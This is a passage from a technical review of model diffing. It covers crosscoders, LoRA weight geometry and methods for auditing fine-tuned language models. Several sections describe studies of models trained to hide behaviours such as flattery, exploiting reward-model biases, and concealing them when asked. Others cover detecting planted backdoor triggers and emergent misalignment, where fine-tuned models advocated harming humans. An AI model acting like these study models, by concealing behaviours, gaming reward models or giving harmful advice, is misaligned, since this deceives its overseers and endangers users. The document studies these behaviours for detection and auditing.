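which rewards short directions. If the base model uses a feature only weakly, the penalty can shrink pⱼ to zero. A second problem affects features that both models use equally. Suppose both represent a concept with a direction of length 1. One shared feature with activation f adds 2f to the penalty. A base-only feature and a tuned-only feature, both with activation f, add f each, which comes to the same total. Training therefore has no reason to prefer the shared feature over the pair, and the pair makes the concept look new.

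To detect these errors, the researchers rescaled each supposedly new feature and measured how well it could explain the base model's activations. In Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, the original method found 3,176 chat-only features, most of which failed the test. Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations in each batch of text, largely solved the problem. Splitting a concept into two features is now wasteful because they take up two of the limited places.

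The remaining chat-only features affected the chat model's behaviour. Minder and colleagues added features to the base model's activations and passed the result through the later layers of the chat model. Adding the half that the improved crosscoder ranked as most specific to chat closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions over the first nine tokens they measured, while adding the other half closed 6%. Many of the chat-only features had clear meanings, such as a user stating something false, and 40% were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's.

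Even these features may not be new. Suppose the base model has a direction for danger that is active in news reports, and fine-tuning makes it active on users' requests. Because only the tuned model has this activity on requests, the crosscoder may learn a separate tuned-only feature for them, even though the base model already had the direction. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell a new feature from an old one that is now active in different contexts.

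*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves part of the dictionary for features exclusive to each model. This makes such features easier to find, but the dictionary will contain features labeled exclusive even if the models don't differ. Comparing a model with itself is a good check. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Delta-Crosscoder* for a similar method, which also trains the crosscoder to reproduce the difference between the two models' activations. Each feature has one direction for the base model and one for the tuned model, and they measured one direction's share of the combined length, which is 0.5 when both are equally long. With two identical copies of Llama, the share was between 0.492 and 0.506 for every feature in the part of the dictionary meant for differences.

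The researchers then applied the method to ten models with narrow fine-tuning, for example on false facts or harmful advice. Adding the directions it found to the base model often produced the fine-tuned behaviour. In one case, the base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed with the claim once they added the direction. The weakest result came from a model that had acquired a preference for cats by training on sequences of numbers. Its direction made the base model express affection for animals in general.

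In the models that Kassem and colleagues studied, the later layers could already respond to the direction, and training mainly changed when the earlier layers produce it. Backtracking is a different kind of reuse, because the base model could already represent whatever precedes backtracking and training changed how the later layers respond to it.

### Do adapter features in Gemma differ from base features?

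*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* argues more directly that LoRA creates new features. The study trained adapters for the attention matrices of Gemma-2-9B, using 10,000 Alpaca instructions and ranks of 4, 8, 16 and 32. At six of the 42 layers, it subtracted the base model's activations from the adapted model's and trained a sparse autoencoder on the difference. It then compared each autoencoder's dictionary of 16,384 directions with a published dictionary of the same size for the base model.

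For each adapter feature, the study recorded the cosine with the most similar base feature. The average was about 0.071, which the paper describes as slightly above the roughly 0 expected for random directions. But zero is the expected cosine for a single random pair, and the study took the highest of 16,384 cosines for each adapter feature, which would be above zero even if the directions were random.

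The typical adapter feature in the study was no closer to the base dictionary than a random direction would be. In 3,584 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√3584, or 0.0167. The largest of 16,384 such cosines has a median of about 3.93 standard deviations, or 0.066. In the study, the largest cosine between an adapter feature and the base dictionary had a median between 0.0655 and 0.0671.

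The study also took the 256 strongest directions of each dictionary and measured the angles between the two subspaces. Here too, random subspaces are far from a right angle on average. The cosines of the angles between random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space range from 0 to about

2√[(k/d)(1 − k/d)]

With k = 256 and d = 3,584, the largest cosine is about 0.515, an angle of 59 degrees. The average angle over the whole distribution is 76.6 degrees.

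| Measure | Gemma study | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Best cosine, median | 0.0655–0.0671 | 0.066 |
| Best cosine, mean | 0.070–0.071 | 0.066 |
| Angle between subspaces, mean | 73.7° | 76.6° |
| Angles above 70° | 66% | 75% |
| Angles below 20° | 0% | 0% |

The two subspaces are therefore slightly closer than chance, and a few individual features match far better than chance. In the results the paper lists, 0.2 to 0.6% of adapter features had a best cosine above 0.3, which is 18 standard deviations. That is about 40 to 100 real matches in each dictionary.

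Many of the other features, which look unrelated to the base dictionary, may not represent anything. The comparison included all 16,384 features, but only 10 to 42 were active on an average token in the results the paper lists. A feature that was hardly ever active during training would stay close to its random starting direction. Even well-trained dictionaries can differ, as Shabalin and Piotrowski's two transcoders for the same model did. The Gemma study does not compare two dictionaries for the base model, but lists this as a priority for future work.

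The base dictionary also reconstructed the activation differences poorly. Its relative error ranged from 1.13 to 2.46 across all layers and ranks, while an output of all zeros would have an error of exactly 1. But the dictionary had learned to reconstruct whole activations, and it adds a constant vector to its output that should cancel in the difference between two activations.

The errors at layer 5 fit this explanation well. If the dictionary added a vector of length c at right angles to a difference of length δ, the error would be

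√(1 + c²/δ²)

The average differences had lengths of 18 to 22, depending on the rank, and all four errors imply a c of 41 or 42. This doesn't prove that a constant caused the errors, but one could check by giving the dictionary a vector of zeros. A fairer test would reconstruct the adapted and base activations separately and subtract the results, so that the constant cancels. The dictionaries trained on differences had errors of only 0.34 to 0.65, but their training data gave them an advantage.

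It is also unclear how much of the difference comes directly from the adapters. The paper treats the difference as BAx, but BAx is only the change an adapter makes to the output of its own matrix. The difference in the residual stream also includes the resulting changes in the outputs of the frozen MLP layers and later attention blocks. At rank 4, the average length of the difference grew from 18 at layer 5 to 61 at layer 18 and 321 at layer 38. This fits Billa's finding that activation changes increase with depth, though the residual stream itself may also have grown.

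Another measure in the study suggests that the differences in late layers are closely tied to what the base model already represents. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the similarities between inputs in one set of activations match those in another. CKA between the base activations and the difference was 0.05 to 0.08 at layer 18 but about 0.67 to 0.69 at layer 38.

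The adapted models gave the same outputs as the base model on the test prompts, so the study had no new behaviour to trace back to the features and could not test whether any of them mattered.

### What would a sound test of novelty need?

A sound test would start with two dictionaries trained on the base model from different random weights. The share of features in one that have no match in the other gives the failure rate without fine-tuning, and random directions give the match score to expect from unrelated features. Adapter features should count as unmatched only if they match the first base dictionary clearly worse than the second dictionary's features do. The unmatched features should also reappear when the adapter and its dictionary are retrained from new random weights, and the comparison should exclude features that are almost never active.

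For LoRA, it would help to record the adapter output BAx at each adapted matrix, as well as the difference in the residual stream, to separate what the adapter adds from how the frozen layers respond. It would also help to check whether a few base features added together can reproduce the supposedly new direction, since a combination of old features can have a low cosine with each of them.

Geometry can't settle the question without causal tests. Removing the feature from the tuned model should weaken the new behaviour more than removing a random direction of the same size. If it does, two tests on the base model can help to identify what changed:

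| Is the direction active in the base model on ordinary text? | Does adding it to the base model produce the behaviour? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | An old feature with a new effect |
| No | Yes | An old response with a new trigger |
| Yes | Yes | An old feature that is now active at different times or strengths |
| No | No | Possibly a new feature |

The backtracking direction belongs in the first row. Landing in the last row would be the best evidence that a feature is new, but the base model might fail to respond only because the researcher added the direction at the wrong layer or strength. The researcher would have to try a range of layers and strengths before calling the feature new.

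## What can be learned from the adapter weights alone?

Anyone who has a fine-tuned model and its base model can subtract one set of weights from the other and study the difference without running either model. This helps when the developer hasn't published the training data, or when the model has a behaviour that doesn't appear in conversation. The difference shows how concentrated the change is, and a classifier can infer some facts about the training data from it. But finding out what a given direction responds to usually requires running text through the model.

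### How concentrated is an update?

The singular value decomposition splits an update into terms σuvᵀ, each of which acts like a rank-1 adapter that reads along v and writes along u. The strengths σ, called singular values, are numbered from largest to smallest.

The squared size of the update, which is the sum of the squares of all its entries, equals the sum of the squared singular values. The stable rank compares this sum with its largest term:

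stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

| Singular values | Squared size | Stable rank | Squared size kept by one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 3, 1 | 110 | 1.10 | 91% |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 100 | 4 | 25% |

No rank-1 matrix is closer to the full update than its strongest term. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the general theorem that keeping the k strongest terms produces the best rank-k approximation, with a squared error equal to the sum of the discarded σ². In the first example, that error is 3² + 1² = 10.

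The best approximation of the weights may still approximate the model's behaviour poorly, because squared size counts every input direction equally. Suppose the inputs in the first example typically have a component of 0.1 along v₁ and 1 along v₂. The first term then adds a vector of length 1 and the second adds one of length 3, so keeping only the first would discard most of the update's effect.

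### Finding hidden behaviours with one direction

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for testing methods that look for hidden behaviours. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Half the models learned their behaviour from synthetic documents describing it, and half from conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit its behaviour, giving one model for each combination of behaviour, training data and method. They also released smaller versions based on Qwen 3 14B.

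*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) tries to undo a model's concealment of its hidden behavior by rank truncation, which keeps only the largest singular component of each matrix's update and adds it to the base model. In one adapter whose spectrum the study plotted, most of the updates had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so the largest component accounted for at least half of the update's squared Frobenius norm.

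In the initial experiments, each truncated model answered 15 general prompts about its unusual habits. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the test succeeded if any guess was right. The success rate was 85 to 98% for models trained on documents, but only 18 to 38% for models trained on transcripts. In one example, a model trained to praise Anthropic researchers gave a bland answer about hedging when it had its full adapter. With the truncated adapter, it wrote that it might be too agreeable with users who claim certain professional affiliations.

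AuditBench's own tests, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator, make the success on document-trained models less surprising. Haiku found the behaviour in 35.5% of cases with ordinary chat. With a tool that used another model to write many passages for the target model to continue as plain text, the success rate on document-trained models rose to 82.6 or 86.6%, depending on the secrecy training. That tool needs no access to the weights. Truncation did somewhat better still, but GPT-5 may account for part of the difference.

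### Does the strongest direction hold the behaviour?

The researchers suggest that the strongest direction holds the behaviour and the weaker ones hold the training against admitting it. The way Sheshadri and colleagues built the models makes this more plausible than it would be for most fine-tunes. They trained a rank-64 adapter for the behaviour, froze it, trained another adapter for secrecy, and added the two:

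ΔW = ΔW_behaviour + ΔW_secrecy

If the behaviour and the secrecy were each a single direction pair, at right angles to the other on both the input and output sides, the decomposition would separate them exactly, and truncation would keep the stronger one. For example, if the behaviour had a strength of 10 and the secrecy 3, truncation would keep the behaviour. If the secrecy's strength were 12 instead, truncation would keep the secrecy and remove the behaviour. If the two overlapped, the strongest direction would be a mixture of both.

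Some overlap is likely in AuditBench. The secrecy training also included conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, and it took place with the behaviour adapter already active.

The difference between the two groups of models gives the hypothesis some support. Updates in the document-trained models had lower stable ranks, so they may separate more cleanly. However, even before secrecy training, document-trained models confessed 59% of the time, compared with 10.5% for transcript-trained models. Even if truncation completely removed the secrecy training, most transcript-trained models would still reveal little when asked. This could explain the gap without any difference in the geometry of the weights.

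Truncation also shrinks the update, and any shrinking might disrupt secrecy more easily than the behaviour. Researchers could check this by scaling the whole update down to the size of its strongest term and asking the same 15 questions. They could also remove only the strongest direction, which should leave secrecy without the behaviour if that direction carries the behaviour and the rest carry secrecy. It would be more direct to retrain the two adapters with AuditBench's published pipeline, keep them separate, and measure how much of the strongest direction comes from each.

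*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also reports a method that works as well as truncation without using the weights. It exaggerates the differences between the fine-tuned model's token scores and those of a reference model, which reveals words the fine-tuned model would otherwise almost never produce. The hidden information is therefore still present in the full model's output probabilities, so recovering it doesn't show that one direction contains it.

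The researchers also tried truncation on a model from earlier work that had learned to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One bias was a preference for code whose variable names follow a certain style. The investigator could make only ten guesses.

| Directions kept per matrix | Biases identified | Did the investigator mention reward models? |
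|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 3 | No |
| 3 | 3 | Yes |

This model's matrices had much higher stable ranks than those in AuditBench, as one would expect if the biases occupied many directions. The result fits the hypothesis, but three correct guesses from a single model are weak evidence. An auditor doesn't know how many behaviours a model has, so truncating to rank 1 could easily discard the important one.

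### Can the weaker directions be ignored?

In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two rank-64 adapters for the same base model by preference tuning, which uses pairs of answers to train a model to favour the better one. One adapter was trained mainly on short, direct problems, and the other on a set with more multi-step problems. The researchers split each update into its 16 strongest directions (the "head") and the other 48 (the "tail"), then loaded and tested each part alone.

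The tests included familiar kinds of problem, unfamiliar ones, and traps designed to expose shortcuts. The table gives accuracy as a percentage, averaged over two wordings of each test.

| Training and parts loaded | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.5 | 6.2 | 29.2 |
| Direct, whole adapter | 22.8 | 5.3 | 50.0 |
| Direct, head | 0.9 | 2.7 | 13.2 |
| Direct, tail | 14.5 | 6.2 | 28.9 |
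| Multi-step, whole adapter | 23.0 | 2.1 | 49.9 |
| Multi-step, head | 4.3 | 16.0 | 45.0 |
| Multi-step, tail | 14.5 | 6.2 | 28.2 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the head produces the main effect and that the tail is weak by itself. The same tail does not help the base model, but adding it to the direct adapter's head raises accuracy on familiar problems from 0.9% to 22.8%. The effects of the two parts are not additive, so testing each alone is misleading about their combined effect. Some of the head's failures may be formatting errors, since the scoring counted only what followed the marker "FINAL:".

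The researchers then combined the head of each adapter with the tail of the other. The scores of these mixtures differed from those of their heads alone by an average of about 3 percentage points, while adding a head's own tail changed its scores by an average of 12 or 20 points. So a tail seems to work only with the head it was trained alongside. Rank truncation, which keeps only the strongest part of an update, can therefore produce behaviour that the whole update doesn't.

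The tail also helped during training. When the researchers removed it after every step in further runs, accuracy on familiar problems reached only 16.3% with direct training and 19.8% with multi-step training. Ordinary training raised accuracy from 13.9% to 27.8% and 32.5%, respectively.

These updates may look much less concentrated than AuditBench's because Zhang and colleagues used a different measure, the effective rank. With pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …), it is

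effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Effective rank gives small singular values more influence than stable rank does, because it doesn't square them. For singular values of 10, 3 and 1, it is 2.14, nearly twice the stable rank. In a run with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the median effective rank was 42 out of a possible 64 at the end of training. The three largest singular values were about 0.0170, 0.0069 and 0.0059. If the other 61 were all close to 0.00105, the update would look spread out by effective rank (42) but concentrated by stable rank (1.5).

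In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) fully fine-tuned three models on classification tasks where a misleading cue often goes with the right answer. In one dataset, for instance, mentions of certain identity groups tend to occur in comments labelled toxic. Keeping only the strongest 5 to 20% of directions shrank the accuracy gap between examples that fit the cue and examples that don't by 23 to 68% across the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy fell by less than 2 points. These are the best results among several cutoffs, so a cutoff chosen in advance might do less well.

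Sun and Troitskii propose that the strong directions hold the task and the weak ones hold the shortcut, but one of their experiments fits this poorly. They added a marker to every negative film review, so the marker alone was enough to classify a review. The fine-tuned model learned the marker and scored only about 51% on a balanced test. If strong directions hold whatever the model learns most clearly, the marker should have survived truncation, which removes the weak directions. Instead, its influence faded and accuracy rose towards the base model's 87%. Truncation may therefore work partly by undoing fine-tuning in general, and they acknowledge that this is possible on the other datasets too.

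They also argue that LoRA updates lack this separation, because adapters of rank 16 to 256 relied on the shortcut about as much as full fine-tuning did. But they tested only whole adapters. Finding out whether an adapter's weak directions hold the shortcut would require removing those directions.

### Predicting what an adapter does

W2T, the method that Han and colleagues use to put adapters into a standard form, goes on to make predictions from the result. It first finds the singular directions without forming the large matrix ΔW. It writes B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A, where the columns of each Q have length 1 and are at right angles, so that

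BA = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ

Only the r × r matrix in brackets then needs decomposing, which takes about 0.8 milliseconds instead of 73. A small transformer is trained on the directions and strengths from every layer, using adapters with known labels.

W2T's accuracy at recognising attributes of the training data varied greatly. Han and colleagues measured it as the chance that W2T ranks an adapter trained on data with an attribute above one trained on data without it, so guessing would score 50%. For image-generator adapters, W2T scored 89.6% on attributes of faces and 73.7% on traits of birds. For Llama-3.2-3B adapters trained on text expressing particular emotions, it scored only 61.3%.

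W2T did much better at predicting how well Llama adapters would score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Its average error was 0.32 percentage points, and its ranking of the adapters correlated at 0.95 with the true ranking. Without further training, the same network also found adapters for related tasks in a mixed collection. On a scale where 100 means a perfect list of ten results, it averaged 65.7, while comparing the raw weights averaged 35.7. For GSM8K adapters, however, comparing the raw weights worked better (33.4 against 25.0).

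None of these predictions explains how an adapter works. The ARC-Easy adapters differed in their training settings, and a high learning rate might leave an unusually large update as well as a damaged model. A classifier could then predict poor accuracy from size alone. A simple regression using only the singular values as inputs, not the directions, would test this. Even if the directions were essential, a correct label such as "mathematics" would not show what the adapter detects or how the frozen layers use its output. A classifier also needs labelled examples, so it isn't suited to finding a behaviour that nobody has thought to label.

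*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) describes a method for describing weight changes in sentences instead of labels. The method trains an adapter on many weight changes with known effects. When researchers add that adapter to another fine-tuned model, the model describes how its own behaviour has changed. This description could help an auditor decide what to test for, but it doesn't identify the directions that cause the behaviour.

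### Giving a direction a meaning

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) take the 20 strongest output directions from the update to each O matrix and down projection, and record how closely the model's activations line up with each one. During normal use, an unusually high or low value suggests that the input has triggered something the model learned in fine-tuning. In most of the models with planted triggers, this method flagged at least 93% of the responses to prompts containing a trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts. In one LoRA model it flagged only 67%, probably because the trigger words were common in the ordinary text.

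In one of these models, a direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so rank truncation would have removed it.

The directions come from the weights, but Zhong and Raghunathan needed text to interpret them. They ran three published chat models on a million conversations and had GPT-5.1 describe what the ten highest and ten lowest examples for each direction had in common. Between 47% and 67% of the descriptions contained the word "multilingual", which does little to distinguish one direction from another. A behaviour that never came up in the conversations could not appear in the descriptions.

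Some of the more specific descriptions led to correct predictions. Qwen 2.5 7B had 26 directions related to emoji, compared with two for Llama 3.1 8B and one for OLMo 7B. On 50 suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in half its responses, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The number of directions was only a rough guide, since OLMo had fewer than Llama but used emoji more often.

### Low rank is not the same as few changed weights

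LoRA limits an adapter's rank, so low rank is not evidence about the task. A low stable rank is more informative. The product of two random matrices of rank 64 and width 4,096 would have a stable rank of roughly 40 or more, compared with 1 to 2 in the AuditBench adapter, so training must have concentrated the adapter's update in a few directions. Balzano and colleagues describe a similar tendency in networks trained without a rank limit, although the theory behind it is almost entirely about linear networks.

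Reinforcement learning can leave most weights unchanged and still produce a nearly full-rank update. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared published models before and after full fine-tuning by reinforcement learning or preference tuning. Between 68.5 and 96% of the weights were effectively unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15% unchanged. In the four models with rank measurements, the average rank of the updates was 99.2 to 99.8% of the maximum. The changes were also spread fairly evenly over the layers and matrices.

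A matrix can have very few non-zero entries and still have full rank. For example, only 0.02% of the entries in a 4,096 × 4,096 identity matrix are non-zero, but its rank is 4,096. A rank-1 adapter, by contrast, can change all 16.8 million entries in a matrix of that size using one pair of directions.

Mukherjee and colleagues retrained two models, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The retrained models scored an average of 1.6 and 2.4 points higher than the originals. Training this small set of weights was therefore enough, but that doesn't make the update any easier to interpret as directions.

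Rounding may also contribute to both findings. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart. Changes of less than half that amount can vanish when the model is saved, while slightly larger ones are rounded up to the full 0.00006. After rounding, a small rank-1 change could therefore affect few weights and have nearly full rank.

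Rank also counts every direction, however weak. If one singular value is 10 and the other 4,095 are 0.01, the matrix has full rank but a stable rank of 1.004. Nearly full-rank updates are therefore compatible with the earlier finding that a single direction per matrix, scaled up, can preserve most of the reasoning gain from reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues' figures don't include stable ranks, so they don't show how concentrated these updates are.

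## Does a concentrated change predict how the model behaves?

A concentrated change often shows what the training data was about, but it is a poor guide to how broadly the model's behaviour has changed. A change is concentrated if fine-tuning shifts the residual stream along one or a few directions, regardless of which weights produce the shift.

### Reading the training subject from unrelated text

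*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with their original models, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six had learned to give harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Another six played a guessing game in which they had to hide a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats from training on number sequences. Most of the 33 were LoRA fine-tunes.

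The researchers ran both versions of each model on 10,000 ordinary texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions j, they took the activations h at the middle layer and calculated the average difference:

δⱼ = average over texts of (h_tuned,j − h_base,j)

Changes that vary from text to text tend to cancel in this average. What remains is whatever fine-tuning adds regardless of the text.

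They then used Patchscope, a method that decodes a vector with the model's own later layers. They gave the tuned model a prompt that repeats several tokens, such as "man" after "man" and "hello" after "hello", and ends with a question mark. They replaced the middle-layer activation at the question mark with a multiple of δ. The repetition makes the model likely to produce a token related to the vector. They used three such prompts and kept only tokens that ranked high in all of them. They used a language model to choose the multiple that gave the most coherent list.

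For a model trained on risky financial advice, the list included "stocks" and "investments". For the cat model, "cat" ranked fifth, "tiger" ninth and "kitty" tenth, although an arrow copied from the prompt had 95% of the probability. Across the types of model, 20 to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant at the best of the five positions. Choosing the best position raises these percentages, but the same procedure found far fewer relevant tokens in the models' ordinary activations. Patchscope also worked better than the logit lens, which often fails in the middle layers.

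Minder and colleagues also used steering to read the shift. They added a multiple of δ at every token while the tuned model answered 20 everyday requests, using the largest multiple that kept the text coherent. The steered answers generally resembled the training data closely. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat model wrote about a "cozy cat coffee".

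To measure how useful these clues were, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out the purpose of each fine-tune. Other agents could only chat with the models. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

| Agent's information | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher (%) | Grade 4 or higher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and steered text | 0 | 82 | 24 |
| Tokens and steered text | 5 | 91 | 30 |
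| Chat only | 50 | 39 | 1 |

The agent with the clues did far better, even without prompting the models. But a grade of 2 is easy to get. The agent only had to identify baking as the topic of a false fact, without saying what the model falsely believed, or name the field of the harmful advice. Without prompts, it reliably noticed harmful data or odd behaviour in only three of the six models trained on harmful advice. A model trained on sound financial advice would probably also produce "stocks" and "investments", so these tokens are weak evidence of whether the advice is safe.

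*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds a similar gap between tasks using another method, a system trained to describe activation differences in sentences. The system names the secret word for most of the guessing-game models but does worse than Minder's method on models trained on harmful advice, perhaps because its descriptions put the data's format before its subject.

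### Why would training add a constant shift?

Minder and colleagues suggest that the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can predict the documents better by treating all text as if it were about baking. Training doesn't penalise this because the data includes no texts on other subjects, such as football.

They tested this by removing the change along δ in models that had learned false facts. At every token, they replaced the tuned activation's component along δ with the base model's:

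h′ = P h_base + (I − P) h_tuned, P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

The matrix P keeps only the part of a vector along δ, and I − P keeps the rest. Replacing activations along δ raised prediction loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested, so the shift was helping the models predict those documents. On ordinary text, loss fell in Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, which fits the overfitting account. In Gemma 3 1B it rose slightly, by about as much as it did when replacing activations along unrelated directions. Gemma had moved further from its base model, so any replacement was disruptive.

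This test shows that the direction matters for prediction, but it doesn't establish that the model learned only a constant addition, because the replacement also removes any change along δ that varies with the text. Prediction loss doesn't measure whether the model still believed the false facts afterwards.

There is stronger evidence that a constant vector can be enough for some behaviours. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* reports that training such vectors from scratch, without LoRA, produced the same surprisingly broad generalisation. This worked even for a backdoor, a behaviour that should appear only after a trigger, although the vector was always present. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding the main direction of LoRA's activation differences as a steering vector also reproduced the trained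 behaviour. However, the adapter may also produce the behaviour in other ways.

### What happens when the training data includes other text?

If the shift comes from training on a single subject, adding unrelated text should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 synthetic documents about a false fact and added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Adding one web text for every ten documents made the traces much weaker. With equal numbers of each, the investigating agents no longer averaged a grade above 2.

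A simple calculation suggests that the models did more than learn a smaller constant. Suppose a shift of strength s has a loss of (1 − s)² on baking text and s² on other text. If a fraction p of the training text is about baking, the total is

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s²

which is smallest when s = p. With one unrelated text for every ten about baking, the best constant shift would still have a strength of 0.91. The much larger drop in the traces suggests that the models learned to make the change mainly on relevant text. This is only a rough comparison, because token lists and steered text may not weaken in proportion to the shift.

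Part of the drop may also come from weaker learning. The models learned the false facts less firmly when their training included other text, especially Llama 3.2 1B, whose traces disappeared with the smallest amount of added web text. With fewer training documents, the traces were weaker and the models again learned the false facts less firmly.

When Minder and colleagues retrained nine LoRA models using full fine-tuning, covering three false facts in each of three base models, the traces became slightly stronger. LoRA's limit on rank therefore can't be the main cause of the constant shift. They also tried to prevent the shift by removing the five δ directions from the middle layer throughout training, but substantial traces remained. Other directions may have come to serve the same purpose during training.

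Broader fine-tuning left much weaker traces. Comparisons of three base models with their chat versions showed no clear trace, apart from a few ambiguous Chinese phrases in Qwen3 1.7B. Three models trained on biomedical, food or satellite images had weak traces. But false facts still left clear traces when the researchers compared a chat model fine-tuned on them with its original base model, even though that comparison also included the changes from chat training.

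### Can a few directions make a model misbehave broadly?

The main test is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. The first demonstration fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the fine-tuned model advocated eradicating humanity and suggested violence as a way to make money when asked questions unrelated to programming. Later experiments produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter, so an update confined to one pair of directions can change behaviour broadly.

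Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that a model can learn to give bad advice on the training subject alone if training includes an extra KL divergence term. Without that term, training favours general misalignment, which achieves a lower loss and is less sensitive to perturbations. Different harmful datasets led to the same direction for general misalignment, and researchers could use that direction to control the behaviour. Experts in a pre-registered survey had failed to predict that the misalignment would be so broad.

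The form of a LoRA update suggests one reason why the general solution may be easier. A rank-1 adapter can make the model misbehave everywhere by adding the right output direction *b* on most tokens. To limit the misbehavior to medical questions, it would also need an input direction *a* that responds to medicine and gives nearly zero on everything else. Learning this selectivity brings no benefit if the training data contains only medical questions.

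Superposition could also explain how a model trained to give risky financial advice becomes more harmful in general. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes an account in which strengthening one feature also strengthens others whose directions overlap with it. For example, if two feature directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.3, moving the activation by 10 along the first also moves it by 3 along the second. The survey reports measurements that fit this account in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama and gpt-oss families. The two explanations are compatible, since overlap could make the general direction easy to find.

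In both cases the activations should shift in similar ways on training questions and unrelated ones. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested this with LoRA fine-tunes of two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. They found the principal directions of the shifts on training prompts and tried to reconstruct the shifts on test prompts from them. If μ is the average training shift, v₁ to v_k are the principal directions and x is the shift on one test prompt, the reconstruction is

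x̂ = μ + Σⱼ [(x − μ)·vⱼ] vⱼ

At the last token of the prompt, the cosine between x and x̂ reached about 0.7 to 0.9. This substantial overlap required 128 directions, and the match improved steadily as the researchers added directions. The result therefore supports a shared subspace rather than a single constant shift. Even if an adapter writes only one direction, later layers can turn it into a more varied change.

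The test prompts also didn't all respond alike. Those with activations closer to the subspace of the training prompts before fine-tuning shifted more in the way the training prompts did. With 128 directions, a curve based on this overlap explained 84% of the variation at the middle layer, compared with 3% when Zhang and colleagues used random directions. At the last layer, it explained only 26%. The breadth of a change may therefore depend on which prompts the model already represents similarly, and counting the adapter's directions would not reveal this.

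The same study supports Soligo's claim that the narrow solution is hard to reach. Models with a lower loss on the harmful training data generally became more misaligned. Changing the learning-rate schedule did not produce a run that learned the data equally well and behaved much better elsewhere. On test sets of at least 200 questions, the largest improvement in behavior for equal learning was about 2 to 5 points on a 100-point scale.

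However, some of the misalignment may come from fine-tuning itself. Zhang and colleagues also trained on human-written answers to chemistry questions online. Even the most upvoted answers caused some misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones. Fine-tuning may partly overwrite a model's earlier safety training, even when the new data is harmless.

Adding unrelated chat data weakened the readable traces in the models trained on harmful advice, but the models remained misaligned. Minder and colleagues found that the subject of the advice affected how misaligned the models were far more than the added chat data did. The constant shift can therefore shrink without a matching drop in misbehaviour. Either a weak shift is enough to cause the misalignment, or much of the misalignment depends on changes that the average over ordinary text doesn't capture.

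### How broad is the misbehaviour?

Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment with a handful of open questions. A language model judges each answer, and the misalignment rate is the share of coherent answers that fall below a cutoff. Domingues and colleagues point to earlier work in which the rate changed substantially when researchers scored the same answers with a different judge or cutoff. They built a larger test with 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. For each behaviour, they compared the rate before fine-tuning, r, with the rate afterwards, r′:

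Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 20% to 60% gives a Δ of 0.5, since it is half the largest possible rise. The researchers trained one rank-32 adapter for each pairing of eight models and 13 datasets, 104 adapters in all. The average Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 0.306 and Gemma-4-31B averaged 0.079.

All these adapters had the same maximum rank, so maximum rank doesn't predict how widely a model will misbehave, though the adapters may have differed in stable rank. Ministral also lost nearly 7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so part of its high score may reflect worse answers overall. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

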